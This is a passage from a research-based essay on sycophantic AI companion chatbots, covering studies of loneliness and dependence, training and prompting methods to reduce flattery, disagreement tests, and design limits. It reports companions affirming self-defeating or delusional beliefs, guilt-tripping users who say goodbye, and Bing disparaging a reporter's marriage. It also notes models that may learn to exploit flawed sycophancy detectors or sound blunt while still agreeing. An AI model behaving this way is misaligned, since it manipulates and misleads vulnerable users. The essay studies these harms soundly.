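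The order of events doesn't establish the cause. Suppose Dana falls out with Kate in January, talks to Tom more by May and feels isolated by September. The surveys would show that chatbot use rose before isolation did, although the quarrel may have caused both. Folk and Dunn asked about breakups, moves and other major events, but they couldn't ask about everything. Folk cautioned against calling the pattern a "spiral" for this reason. He compared chatbots to "social junk food" because they feel good at the time but may nourish people less than human relationships do.

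Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and heard back from 439 of them about a year later. Those who were still heavily engaged spent less time with people in person and had lower wellbeing. The researchers think time with chatbots may have replaced time with people.

That could be right, but the same follow-up survey measured current chatbot use, time with people and current wellbeing, so someone whose friends had moved away might have turned to Character.AI afterwards. Initial engagement did not directly predict wellbeing a year later. The indirect link, through continued use, was tiny, about 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations.

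Other research has found the same association. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites Dong and colleagues' meta-analysis of 21 papers, which linked chatbot use and loneliness in both directions. More surveys of this kind would make the association more certain but wouldn't explain it. Neither of the year-long studies measured how agreeable people's chatbots were, so their results can't be attributed to the pleaser problem in particular.

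### Dependence and addiction

Some users describe themselves as addicted. PsyPost reports on an analysis of 334 online posts and comments. Many of the people posting wrote that chatbots dominated their thoughts or that they had tried and failed to quit. The researchers attributed much of this to how easily chatbots give people exactly what they ask for. The posts show that some people are struggling, but not how common this is, because people without a problem have little reason to post.

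*Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review, finds that the evidence falls short of establishing emotional dependency on AI companions as a clinical disorder. It describes emotional dependency between people as excessive reliance that may involve compulsive behaviour and crowd out other support. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, an editorial, proposes the term "AI attachment dysregulation" for lasting distress or disruption when someone can't adapt to changes in a particular AI relationship. It presents this as an idea to test, not an established syndrome.

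Measurement is part of the difficulty. According to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, many questionnaires on AI dependence are adapted from ones for social media or smartphones, and some may mix emotional dependence with practical reliance. If Scott, the software engineer whose companion Sarina also helped with his code, said that he couldn't manage without ChatGPT, he could mean that he was attached to Sarina or that he needed help with his work. Another review, *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, describes research that treats a feeling of "incompleteness" without AI as a sign of a deep emotional bond, although people can feel much the same when they leave their phone at home.

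Distress at losing a companion isn't enough to show addiction. Ayrin grieved for each version of Leo, her AI companion, but people also grieve for friends. Stronger evidence would be that someone keeps using a companion despite clear harm and can't stop when they try. Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial was too short to show this.

Of the 439 people who answered the second Character.AI survey, 108 had stopped using the service. Those who had used it most intensely at the start were more likely to continue, but those who had used it mainly for companionship were not. The survey didn't cover whether people who continued had wanted to quit, and people who quit may have been less willing to answer it.

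### Who may benefit

The clearest long-term benefit may come from using AI to prepare for contact with people. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes an experiment in which participants thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with an AI, and the rest talked to an AI about something unrelated. Those who prepared were more likely to go through with the conversation. The AI's supportive manner didn't seem to harm the real conversation, even when it went differently from the one with the AI.

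Dana could use Tom this way to work out how to tell Kate that she was hurt. Everyone in the experiment talked to an AI, so it isolates the effect of practice, but it didn't vary how much the AI agreed with people. It also only covered preparation for a single conversation. Dana's companion would have to encourage her to go back to her sister.

People who find social situations hard may value practising with a companion that doesn't judge them. But Shaqeel (2025), in *AI Companionship I*, warns that the lack of judgement may also lead people with autism or social anxiety to rely on a companion too much. Whether the practice helps them therefore depends partly on whether they go on to use what they practised with other people.

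Shaqeel reports that in a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, thirty said it had curbed their suicidal thoughts and helped them avoid suicide. This is only 3% of the sample, and nobody can know what those thirty would have done without it. But their accounts deserve some weight, and there would be a strong case for keeping a product that prevented even a few deaths.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a more controlled study, in which students had a wellness-oriented companion for six weeks. Their emotional and general wellbeing improved compared with students who were not assigned the app. The result was better than Sam's, perhaps because the app was meant to improve health rather than to be a friend. The control groups may also explain the difference, because Sam's users did no better than people who wrote in a journal, while the students without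 the app may have been given nothing in its place.

People with nobody else to talk to may have the most to gain from companions, but the trials above did not single them out. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher on the study of Sam, noted that university students have many chances to socialise and that companions might be more valuable to isolated older people. She compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving and there is nothing else. But she also says nobody yet knows whether chatbots help severely lonely people, who may be more vulnerable to further isolation.

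Benefits and harms can also occur together. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) describes research by Yuan and colleagues on companion users' social media posts. In interviews, users said companions gave them validation and a chance to rehearse social situations, but the analysis of posts found increases in several kinds of distress among companion users. The researchers did not assign anyone to use a companion, so whatever led people to start using one may also have caused some of the distress.

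### Suicides and delusions

The most serious allegations concern the suicides of teenagers. Sewell Setzer III's mother holds Character.AI responsible for his death, and Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI after their son's death, in a case about ChatGPT, a general chatbot. Character.AI has settled several such lawsuits. Those cases ended without a verdict, so they don't establish whether the company's chatbots caused or contributed to the deaths.

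Renwen Zhang and colleagues, whose research Shaqeel summarises, found several cases in which Replika affirmed users' self-defeating remarks. Sycophancy could do the most damage in such cases, because someone who writes that everyone would be better off without them needs a reply that disputes it. Conversation records can show what a chatbot wrote, but not what the person would have done after a different reply, and suicide usually has more than one cause.

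Psychiatric Times (2026) warns that companions designed to agree can reinforce psychotic beliefs, suicidal feelings and eating disorders. This is plausible, because a friend might question someone's belief that the neighbours are spying on them, while an agreeable companion might help them look for evidence. Conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs were rare in Anthropic's study of Claude, but more than a billion people use AI, so even a low rate could affect many people.

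It is hard to tell whether a chatbot started a delusion or strengthened an existing one, because someone who is becoming psychotic may talk to a chatbot more as a result of the illness. Researchers can't ethically assign people at risk to a chatbot that agrees with their delusions, so better evidence would probably have to come from comparing companies' conversation logs with medical records.

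## Building a companion that can disagree

An agreeable companion may fail to dispute a delusion or a suicidal thought. One trained only to object may dispute the belief and ignore the user's distress. Developers can build in disagreement at several points, from the training examples to the tests a model must pass before release, but first they need to know what a good objection looks like.

### Three replies to Dana

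Tom could answer Dana's message about the missed birthday in at least three ways. For each reply, the table shows separately what Tom tells her about her feelings and about her plan to cut Kate off.

| Reply | Validation | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing | "Of course you're hurt. Anyone would be." | "Cut her off. She's shown you how little you matter to her." |
| Blunt | None | "You're overreacting. She has a tiny baby and it was one birthday. Cutting her off would be a mistake." |
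| Accepting the hurt, questioning the plan | "Of course you're hurt. Anyone would be." | "But she has a tiny baby, and I think cutting her off over one birthday would be a mistake. Has something else happened between you?" |

The first and third replies validate Dana in the same words, and the validation is warranted in both. The first reply is sycophantic only in its judgement. The blunt reply gives the same verdict on the plan as the third, but "You're overreacting" also judges her feelings, which she didn't ask about and can't easily change. The third reply ends with a question that gives Dana a chance to bring up the twenty years of belittling.

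Common measures of sycophancy don't always separate the two columns. ELEPHANT, one of the tests that Naveed and Fain ran on their chatbot personas, checks whether a reply emotionally validates the user, avoids direct guidance, or accepts the user's premise without question. The third reply would fail the first check for validating Dana's hurt, even though that hurt is reasonable. The blunt reply would pass all three, so a developer who aimed only for the lowest total sycophancy score would end up with the blunt Tom.

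### The examples a model learns from

Approval ratings can amplify sycophancy, but much of it may be there before anyone rates a reply. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three small open models. On the ELEPHANT test, sycophancy scores were 41–53% for the raw text-predicting models, 75–84% after training on examples of good replies, and 74–88% after further training on people's preferences between replies. Across three models and three tests, the preference stage raised sycophancy in only four of nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

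This doesn't rule out the thumbs-up signal that OpenAI blamed for its April 2025 update as a cause, because these models learned from prepared comparisons rather than live users' reactions. But it suggests that a developer who corrects only the ratings is starting late. Yang and colleagues also scored each training dataset by how strongly it activated the model's internal pattern associated with sycophancy. In every model, the four highest-scoring datasets came from the example stage. They treat this as suggestive, since a dataset can activate the pattern without causing it.

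The obvious remedy is to train the model on better examples. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) describes an early attempt, in which artificial examples made Google's PaLM models less likely to repeat a user's opinion. The method worked best after the researchers removed examples with claims that the model couldn't judge. Training a model to contradict such claims may simply teach it to disagree with people. A companion also can't judge much of what people tell it about their lives.

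Comparisons carry the same risk if the disagreeing reply always wins, so *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) uses balanced training pairs. In each pair, the user suggests an answer to a trivia question, and the preferred reply corrects it if it is wrong and accepts it if it is right. An equivalent set for companions would include Dana's message about the birthday and another in which she describes twenty years of belittling. Raters would prefer a reply that questions the break in the first case and one that supports it in the second. They would also have to prefer the third reply in the table to both the blunt one and the agreeing one, or the model could learn to be cold.

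### A penalty for agreeing

Developers can also leave the comparisons alone and correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount from the score of any reply that endorses a user's mistaken belief:

> corrected score = score − λ × A

Here A is 1 if the reply endorses the mistake and 0 if it doesn't. The correction applies only to messages in which the user is wrong, so it doesn't punish the model for agreeing with someone who is right. The penalty λ (lambda) is just large enough to stop training from increasing agreement:

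> λ = ln(average for agreeing replies / average for correcting replies) / β

The averages are again of exp(β × score), where β is the tilt strength. If the formula gives a negative number, the penalty is zero, because training already favours correction.

In the earlier example with a tilt strength of 5, the averages were 7.6 and 1, so the penalty is ln(7.6)/5, or 0.41. The penalty exactly cancels the score advantage of agreeing replies, so agreement stays at 50% instead of rising to 88%.

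The calculation is more useful when scores vary within each group. In the example where one agreeing reply in ten encouraged something dangerous, the formula gives a penalty of 0.38. A developer who compared average scores would conclude that no penalty was needed, because agreeing replies scored slightly lower than correcting ones on average. The penalty lowers every agreeing reply's score by the same amount, so the dangerous ones still score lower than the harmless ones.

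Shapira and colleagues prove that this method changes the result of ordinary training less than any other method that keeps training from increasing agreement with mistakes. The chatbot should therefore keep most of what it learned from people's preferences about clarity or tone. In practice, a developer would use one penalty for all messages, because calculating a separate one for each would take too long and might not carry over to new messages. The guarantee then holds only on average, so agreement with mistakes could still rise on some subjects if it fell on others.

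The corrected training also guarantees only that the trained model will be no more sycophantic than the model it started from. If that model already sided with mistaken users three times in four, as Yang and colleagues' findings suggest it might, the training can leave that rate unchanged. A larger penalty would lower agreement. In the example with a tilt strength of 5, a penalty of about 0.85 would cut it from 50% to 10%. But the developer would then have to decide how much agreement is right, because the formula can't determine that.

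It is also hard to decide what A should be. Someone, or more likely another model, has to judge whether the user is mistaken and whether the reply endorses the mistake. This is feasible for trivia. For Dana's message, the software would have to assess whether one missed birthday justifies a break, and recognise that "Of course you're hurt" accepts her feelings without endorsing her plan. A crude detector might count those words as agreement, and training could then remove the sympathy. Shapira and colleagues warn that neutrality is hard to tell from soft endorsement, and that a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit its errors. They haven't tested the full method, but they cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy when software picked the best of several replies.

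### Standing firm without becoming stubborn

A companion that never gives way is no more useful than one that always does. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested four open models for both faults. When a model answered a question correctly, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure. When it answered wrongly, the user gave it a note containing real evidence. A good model would keep its answer in the first case and change it in the second.

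Training models not to cave in often made them worse at learning from evidence. In the clearest case, one of Meta's Llama models gave up correct answers on a fact-checking task 33 percentage points less often after training, but it also corrected its wrong answers about 50 points less often. When the researchers trained for both abilities together, 7 of the 16 combinations of model and task still failed to improve on both. They found that the two behaviours rely on many of the same components inside the models, which may be why it is hard to change one alone.

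Before any of this training, all four models were also less likely to correct themselves when the user stated the evidence ("I think…") than when the same evidence came as a reference note. Some caution about users' claims is sensible for an encyclopedia question. But nearly everything Tom knows about Kate comes from Dana's own statements. If he has learned to treat them as pressure, he may go on defending Kate after Dana has told him about the twenty years. Dana would then be right to stop listening to him, because he would be disagreeing with her for no good reason.

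Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, try to avoid this by splitting the reward into five parts. One rewards resisting pressure, another rewards staying faithful to the evidence in the conversation, and a third discourages agreement as such. Across five models, this reduced sycophancy on every measure they used, by up to 17 points on a test with a kind of pressure absent from training. The separate parts at least let a developer see which behaviour is getting worse. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) similarly recommends, in general terms, rewarding truthful disagreement "when warranted" while keeping supportive behaviour.

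### What to write in the instructions

Most people who configure a companion can't retrain it, but they can write instructions, which have a substantial effect. When Naveed and Fain told GPT-5.4-mini to put accuracy first, the share of replies that accepted a user's premise without question fell from 50% to 20%, and the share that avoided direct guidance fell from 81% to 54%. However, their participants found this version less respectful than the ordinary one.

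The wording of the instruction matters. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) includes a gentle instruction and an assertive one. The gentle one is to consider whether a claim is correct before agreeing and to "gently point that out" if it isn't. The assertive one is to treat users' claims "as hypotheses to evaluate, not as instructions to agree". Both are about claims, but Dana's message also contains a feeling and a plan, and a model that treated her hurt as a hypothesis would be intolerable to talk to.

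Asking a companion to be neutral is unreliable. The neutral chatbot in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* needed a second call to the model to remove validating language, because leaving out any request for flattery wasn't enough. The Stanford researchers found that people discussing a quarrel can take even neutral words as approval. If Tom lists the considerations on both sides and stops, Dana may well conclude that he has no objection.

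Some evidence suggests that pushing a model towards objectivity can also make it evasive. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, asked models to describe what the user was probably looking for. For personal dilemmas and quarrels, the most common two-word phrase in the models' descriptions was "seeking validation". A model that treats Dana's message as a request for reassurance is likely to reassure her. Models that first stated their assumptions could become more sycophantic, even though one might hope that stating the assumption would expose the error.

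Changing the assumptions worked better. The researchers trained a simple program to read each assumption from the activations of two Llama models, then added or subtracted the corresponding pattern, much as Kirk and colleagues did with their steering vector. Weakening the assumption that the user wanted validation or emotional support made replies less validating and more direct. Strengthening the assumption that the user wanted information or practical help made replies slightly less accepting of users' premises. But strengthening the assumption that the user wanted objectivity made replies vaguer, perhaps because a model that avoids opinions also avoids saying anything definite.

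Cheng and colleagues think models misjudge users because the models learned from conversations between people. When annotators read messages that hinted at a wish for reassurance, they expected emotional support or validation in 94% of cases if the message was to a person, but in only 58% if it was to an AI. This gap may not apply to companions. Someone who has set up an affectionate AI boyfriend probably does want comfort, and a developer who suppressed the assumption that users want it would misread many of them. The researchers advise against shifting a model uniformly. They suggest showing people the model's assumptions and letting them correct them, which would let Dana say whether she wants comfort or advice tonight.

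A simpler method is to change the form of the user's message. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 debatable questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, and turned each into statements of varying confidence. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every version, and two of these models then graded all the replies for flattery, excessive agreement and three related faults. The models showed almost no sycophancy when answering questions. They showed more when responding to plain statements, more still when the user wrote "I believe", and the most when the user wrote "I am convinced".

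They then tested ways to use this. The scores below come from their statistical model, and lower means less sycophantic.

| What happens to the user's statement | Sycophancy |
|---|---|
| The model answers it as usual | 1.13 |
| The model answers "without being sycophantic" | 0.51 |
| The model rewrites it as a question, then answers | 0.16 |
| A separate model rewrites it, then the model answers the question | −0.55 |

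Rewriting the statement therefore worked better than forbidding sycophancy. Users can do this themselves for free. Dana, for example, could ask "Is it fair to cut Kate off over this?" instead of announcing that she is doing it. When software rewrites the message for her, the resulting question leaves out how hurt she is. A developer could use the question to work out the judgement and the original message to set the tone, though Dubois and colleagues didn't test this. They warn that aggressive versions of their method could remove empathy where people need it. They also used only single messages, without any persona or history, and most of the replies were only mildly sycophantic to begin with.

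Based on these findings, Dana could add two sentences to the frank Tom's persona: "He tells her that her feelings make sense before he says what he thinks of her plan. He changes his mind when she tells him something new and sticks to his opinion when she only repeats herself." Both describe what Tom does rather than what he avoids, as Replika's makers advise. Dana would need to test whether a given model follows them.

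### Testing for good disagreement

OpenAI released its flattering update without testing it for sycophancy. The most useful sycophancy tests for companions don't require anyone to know who was right in a quarrel. One method is to give the model the same story from each side. Naveed and Fain used 1,591 pairs of Reddit posts, each with an original and a version from the other person's point of view. Ordinary GPT-5.4-mini told both parties they weren't in the wrong in 25% of pairs. That fell to 19% when it was instructed to put accuracy first and rose to 63% with strongly sycophantic instructions. A developer could test Tom by writing Kate's account of the birthday and checking whether he'd support her in cutting Dana off.

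Another method keeps the facts the same and changes only what the user hopes to hear. When users said they really liked a poem, an argument or a piece of mathematical work, the ordinary model's feedback became more positive in 95% of the comparisons that showed a difference. With the accuracy instruction, the figure was 65%, where 50% would mean that the user's opinion had no effect. This suggests that even a fairly strict persona gives feedback that leans towards what the user wants to hear.

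Developers also need the reverse test, in which the facts change and the verdict should too. Without it, they could mistake a stubborn companion for an honest one, as Ma and colleagues' results show.

Short tests can miss problems that build up over time. Cheng and colleagues examined eight very long conversations from six people who had suffered severe psychological harm after chatbots drew them into delusions. In two of the three models they used to analyse the transcripts, assumptions that the user wanted support, company or agreement grew stronger as the conversation went on. Developers should therefore test a companion on the same disagreement twice, on the first day and after months of affectionate history.

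### Antagonistic AI as a design proposal

In *Antagonistic AI*, Cai, Arawjo and Glassman (2024) propose going well beyond polite objections, with systems that are deliberately disagreeable, rude or confrontational, arguing that people sometimes benefit from discomfort. They distinguish AI that plays an opponent, AI that attacks the user's ideas, and AI that attacks the user's behaviour, looks or character. Possible benefits include resilience, stronger ideas and catharsis.

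The researchers tried some of these systems on themselves. One system, called Debbie Downer, harshly criticises any idea it receives, and one researcher went on using it regularly for work. Another researcher described a personal difficulty, got a flippant reply suggesting there were better things to do, and put the phone down and did something else. GPT-4's ordinary reply, an apology and a list of suggestions, had kept the conversation going without easing the distress. But antagonism can also be useless, as when Llama 2 told one of the researchers that "quitting smoking is a stupid idea".

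The researchers then held a two-hour workshop in which 17 people invented antagonistic products, and from this they drew three conditions for responsible design:

- **Consent.** Users choose the antagonism after a thorough briefing and can stop it at any moment. Agreeing to harsh criticism of one's ideas doesn't mean agreeing to attacks on one's identity.
- **Context.** The same remark can help someone one day and hurt them the next, so the system should ask whether the user is ready for it. Software that guesses a person's mood may guess wrong.
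- **Framing.** The user knows what the antagonism is for. In one team's idea, the AI plays a hostile relative so that a young gay person can rehearse coming out.

The woman whose Character.AI companion insulted her and threatened suicide had none of these protections. She hadn't asked for hostility, nothing checked how she was taking it, and she didn't know that the character came with a mental illness. Dana could ask Tom to play an angry Kate for ten minutes before she rings her sister, and she would know why he was being unpleasant and when it would end.

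Cai and colleagues present all this as a provocation and offer no evidence that antagonistic systems work. Their workshop participants came from university mailing lists and the researchers' own contacts, and imagined products rather than using them. The conditions are still useful for milder companions, because frankness can also hurt people who didn't ask for it or who are having a terrible night.

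### Whether being challenged helps

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports the longest trial of a challenging chatbot, which lasted three weeks. The researchers made the chatbot challenging by inserting a hidden exchange at the start, in which the user appeared to ask it to point out flaws and contradictions in their reasoning. People who talked to it felt less understood and less certain of their views than people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot. Their emotional wellbeing was no better or worse.

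That result will disappoint anyone who hopes honesty makes people happier, but it also suggests that regular challenge does little harm to mood, at least among ordinary adults over three weeks. The main reason to want a companion that objects is to avoid bad decisions. The best evidence on that is still the Stanford finding that people were more willing to apologise after non-sycophantic replies. Nobody has followed users long enough to learn whether their decisions turned out better.

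Some people react badly to being challenged. *Polite But Boring?* (2026) reports comments from participants whose chatbot questioned their choices about matters such as food, spending and voting. One "felt offended and kinda upset like I was being shamed" and would probably not have eaten after reading the reply. Another complained that they had asked for help and got a lesson on spending. The first reaction could be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder, even if the chatbot's advice about food was sound.

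It also matters when a companion disagrees. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026), people did short writing tasks with chatbots that applied friction in fixed ways, whatever the user was trying to do. This sometimes made a potentially helpful obstacle frustrating. Tom would soon be tiresome if he asked about the other person's side after every complaint, and Dana would switch the habit off if she could. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* suggests saving interventions for particular signs, such as a user who keeps seeking validation for a weak claim. Dana could then complain about her sister without being challenged each time, and Tom would object when she was about to do something drastic.

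The distinction between validation and judgement matters even more when someone is in acute distress. If Dana wrote that everyone would be better off without her, "You're wrong" would dispute the belief but might also leave her thinking that Tom doesn't want to hear about it. A better reply would follow the same pattern as the third reply about Kate. It would accept that Dana is in pain, say plainly that others would not be better off without her, and help her reach a person who can be with her.

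### Disagreement as a style

A companion can also sound independent without being so. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) had 224 Americans talk with a GPT-4o chatbot about self-driving cars for about six minutes. The chatbot was either complimentary or neutral in tone, and it either shifted its position to match the participant's or kept presenting both sides. Participants then rated how authentic it seemed on a seven-point scale.

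| Tone | Shifts to match the user | Keeps presenting both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

The complimentary chatbot seemed more genuine when it held its position, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a companion to be both affectionate and frank. People apparently grow suspicious of a chatbot that both praises them and agrees with them. But the neutral chatbot seemed more genuine when it gave way. Trust followed the same pattern to the extent that it depended on how authentic the chatbot seemed. The differences are modest, and a chat about cars is very different from a relationship. Still, they suggest that flattery can be harder to notice when a chatbot's manner is neutral.

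A companion company could exploit this without meaning to. If users ask for honesty and then reward agreement, training may produce a character who sounds blunt but still agrees with them. Trained this way, Tom might tell Dana what she wants to hear as if it were a hard truth: "I'll be straight with you, because nobody else will. Most people are too weak to walk away from family. You aren't."

Dana can't detect this from Tom's tone, but she can test for it by varying what she tells him. If she describes the quarrel as a friend's and doesn't say which side she is on, an honest Tom should reach much the same view as before. If she adds that Kate drove three hours with the baby to see her the week before, his view should change. A Tom who is blunt only in style will change his verdict to suit Dana's wishes, but not when the facts change.

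## Limits, endings and the settings that should stay fixed

Dana can write the instructions for the frank Tom in five minutes and remove them in five seconds. On a bad night, she might delete the sentence that makes him question drastic plans, keep the one that makes him affectionate, and ask about Kate again. Whether the software should let her depends on who ought to decide what a companion is like. Users could control everything, they could control a companion's manner while the developer requires a minimum of honesty, or companies and governments could restrict the relationships themselves.

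### Leaving it to the user

Adults may choose flattering friends and newspapers that agree with them, and people who favour full control ask why software should be different. Sara Megan Kay, who considers her Replika companion her husband, told Axios that most people who choose AI companionship "know exactly what we are getting into". She also knows the rest of her life, which no developer does. A developer who makes her companion disagree with her overrules that knowledge on the basis of average harms, and those found in trials so far are small.

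Overruling users would also give more power over them to a company that already shapes how millions of companions behave. OpenAI argues in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that if it trained models to obey instructions only when they fitted its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

But people can only consent to what they know they are choosing. A user who asks for warmth may also get more factual errors, as Ibrahim and colleagues found, and she can't learn this from the settings page.

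Dana's own choices can also conflict. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* distinguishes first-order agency, getting what one wants now, from second-order agency, acting on one's wishes about those wants. A developer who respects Dana's autonomy must still decide whether to follow her request for frankness on Sunday or her decision to delete it on Thursday night. One solution is to let her restrict herself in advance, with a lock that makes frankness take a day to switch off. One young woman did something similar when she put her phone in a drawer to stop herself texting her companion.

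Kate has an interest too. Restricting the user to protect her from a needless break isn't paternalistic, because paternalism means restricting people for their own good. This argument has limits, because human friends give one-sided advice about absent sisters all the time and few people want to regulate them. The main difference is scale, since one company can give the same one-sided advice to millions of people.

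### An adjustable style over a minimum of honesty

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, comes fairly close to the second approach. It separates hard rules, which mostly concern serious dangers and which users can't change, from defaults, which they can. Some defaults are easier to change than others. The model may adapt its tone to hints in the conversation, but only an explicit instruction can override truthfulness and objectivity, which "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". If Dana fills her messages with hearts, Tom may become more affectionate in return, but he shouldn't become readier to agree that Kate is heartless.

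Dana can still switch off truthfulness by asking, so this is a firm default rather than a fixed minimum. A persona also makes it hard to tell what she has asked for. "Always on her side" is an explicit instruction, but it could mean that Tom should support Dana or that he should misjudge the facts in her favour. If it means support, he can comfort her and still mention that Kate's card may be in the post.

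The case for a fixed minimum is that some settings make others worthless. Dana can enjoy being adored by a Tom who does so by design. But she can't use his opinion of her plan if a setting guarantees it, and after a few months she may have forgotten that it does. A minimum could still leave most things to her:

| Setting | Could the user change it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Name, face, humour, emojis | Freely | She doesn't rely on them for advice |
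| Affection | Freely, once the developer has checked that accuracy survives | Warmth can bring errors with it |
| How often the companion volunteers criticism | Mostly, except before drastic or dangerous steps | Some people only want to be heard |
| Jealousy in role play | On request, until she says stop | She may enjoy the drama |
| An honest opinion when she sincerely asks for one | No | Praise is uninformative if the companion can't withhold it |
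| Admitting to being an AI, responding to suicidal danger, stopping when told | No | Failure can do serious harm |

The word "sincerely" allows fiction. If Dana asks Tom to play a pirate who lies about his treasure, the lies don't deceive her.

A developer can't promise that Tom will be right about Kate, since reasonable people would disagree about her. A workable minimum would be consistency. When Dana wants his real opinion, Tom should give roughly the one the same model would give if she described the quarrel without a persona or any hint of what she hoped to hear. The model may still be mistaken, but the persona wouldn't have determined its opinion.

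A company that insisted on honesty could lose users to one that didn't. Naveed and Fain's participants found the persona that put accuracy first less respectful than the ordinary model, and they trusted it less. Better wording might win some of those users back.

### Restricting the relationship

People who favour strict limits can accept all this and still object. Even a completely honest companion could take up evenings that its user would have spent with friends. Attachment also makes consent less reliable, because someone who has loved a companion for two years can't easily weigh whether to leave. And rules about relationships are easier to enforce than rules about honesty. An inspector can more easily check whether an app offers a virtual girlfriend to a thirteen-year-old than whether the girlfriend's praise is warranted.

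The argument is strongest for children, who are still learning how relationships work and whose choices adults already restrict for their own good. Extending it to adults would require better evidence of harm than the trials have produced, and a justification for taking companions away from people such as Vera, who have little other company.

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* compares having a companion with having none and with having a more responsibly designed one. A companion can be better than nothing and still worse than it could have been, which is a reason to try redesigning it before banning it.

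### Recommendations from *Harmful Traits*

The paper recommends many design changes, and four relate most directly to the pleaser problem. It sets out hypotheses about how companions might cause harm, but it presents the changes as preliminary and does not test them.

**No constant amiability.** The paper advises against personas that are "always warm, never critical", a trait it distinguishes from sycophancy. An unconditionally amiable Tom might tell Dana she is wrong about Kate, but he would never get angry with her, however she treated him. Users might learn nothing from their own rudeness and lose patience with people who do get angry. The paper suggests gentle disagreement, and timeouts after hostile exchanges.

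A timeout would look like the companion's refusal, although the company would have imposed it. A user may also be hostile because she is desperate, so timeouts would need an exception for crises. The company also shouldn't profit from a quarrel, as BIMOBIMO could. The closest evidence is the three-week trial in which a challenging chatbot did no measurable harm to people's mood, but that chatbot never sent anyone away.

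A companion with a secure attachment style responds supportively when a user is busy or wants to leave, and is pleased to hear about her other relationships. The paper contrasts this with an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. When the reporter Kevin Roose mentioned a lovely Valentine's Day dinner with his wife, the chatbot replied that the dinner had been boring, that the couple didn't love each other, and that he was in love with the chatbot.

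The paper also recommends that companions avoid expressing fear or suffering without good reason, and that they reassure users with lines such as "I don't experience distress when offline." It proposes both as defaults, so Ayrin could still ask for a possessive boyfriend. Interviews and users' posts show that needy companions distress some people, but can't show how the same people would have fared with a secure one.

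**Natural endings.** Human friendships can fade when someone moves away, but a companion can wait indefinitely. One Replika user quoted in the paper realised that their companion's existence depended on them, and then couldn't bring themselves to talk to her because they didn't know what would become of her if they were gone. One possible model is the Tamagotchi, a virtual pet from the 1990s. Neglected Tamagotchis died, which upset children, but some later ones grew up, found a partner and left home. A companion might similarly become more independent, take longer rests or reach the end of a story.

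This is the most inventive of the four recommendations and perhaps the riskiest. The paper acknowledges that attached users may object vehemently to a programmed death. If Tom announced that he was off to see the world, the company would have ended the relationship and written his excuse, which is the kind of power Lange criticises. A companion that says it longs for rest is also simulating a need, which could make its user feel protective again. It would be safer to let the user start the ending and have the companion wish her well. The young woman who called her companion "a trial run" seems to have reached such an ending without help from the design.

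Companies can also shut a product down. When Electronic Arts closed Pet Society, a virtual pet game, in 2013, players who still looked after their pets protested online. The paper recommends that companies publish a shutdown plan at launch, such as a promise to release the code or let users move their companion elsewhere.

**Support for human ties.** Companions could encourage time with friends, help users rehearse difficult conversations or include several people at once. The app Pengu, for example, has two people look after one virtual pet. This recommendation has the most evidence behind it, because people who prepared for a difficult conversation with an AI were more likely to go through with it. Axios also reports on a Stanford study in which adults with autism practised with Noora, a specialised chatbot, and developed empathy skills that carried over to real interactions. Both cases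 involved practice with a clear purpose, so they don't show that an AI boyfriend that occasionally suggests calling a sister would have the same effect.

### Quiet, goodbyes and memory

Some limits don't require software to judge whether a reply is honest, which makes them easier to enforce.

If Dana tells Tom to leave her alone until morning, a program can hold back his messages until then. Feng and colleagues also recommend making silence the default, so that a message goes out only if the model decides to send one. Several of the open-source systems they examined already block some messages in code, so enforcing quiet is feasible, but nobody has measured whether it makes users happier or less dependent.

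A program can also stop a companion from pleading when its user says goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues, whose study *Harmful Traits* cites, found that popular companions often responded to a goodbye by trying to make the user feel guilty, hinting at something she would miss, or implying that she needed permission to go. In their experiments, such replies kept people chatting, but more out of curiosity or anger than enjoyment, and could make them more inclined to quit the app. This evidence is stronger than the evidence for most of the other limits, though it comes from short chats with people who had no history with the companion. A developer could let the companion send one friendly farewell and then block its messages until the user returns.

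Memory is more complicated because some users don't want to see everything. Feng and colleagues interviewed women who chose not to read their companions' diaries or letters because they wanted to respect the companions' privacy. The researchers therefore propose that users should always be able to inspect and correct records about themselves, including the model's guesses, and actions that affect the outside world, such as purchases or public posts.

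An honest memory page would also have to explain what "delete" does. The companion pulse and the assistant GAIA keep old facts alongside the corrected ones. Leon hides deleted records at once but removes them only after a retention period. Sentient can revise its picture of a user while she is away, and she may notice only that its replies have changed.

The case for open memory rests on this inspection of code and on earlier research showing that users often misunderstand what chatbots retain. Neither shows that an inspectable memory makes a companion less flattering, and it could make one more so. Tom can question the break because of the saved note about Kate's baby, which Dana could delete. She should probably have that right anyway, since the record is about her family, but deleting facts limits how fair a companion can be.

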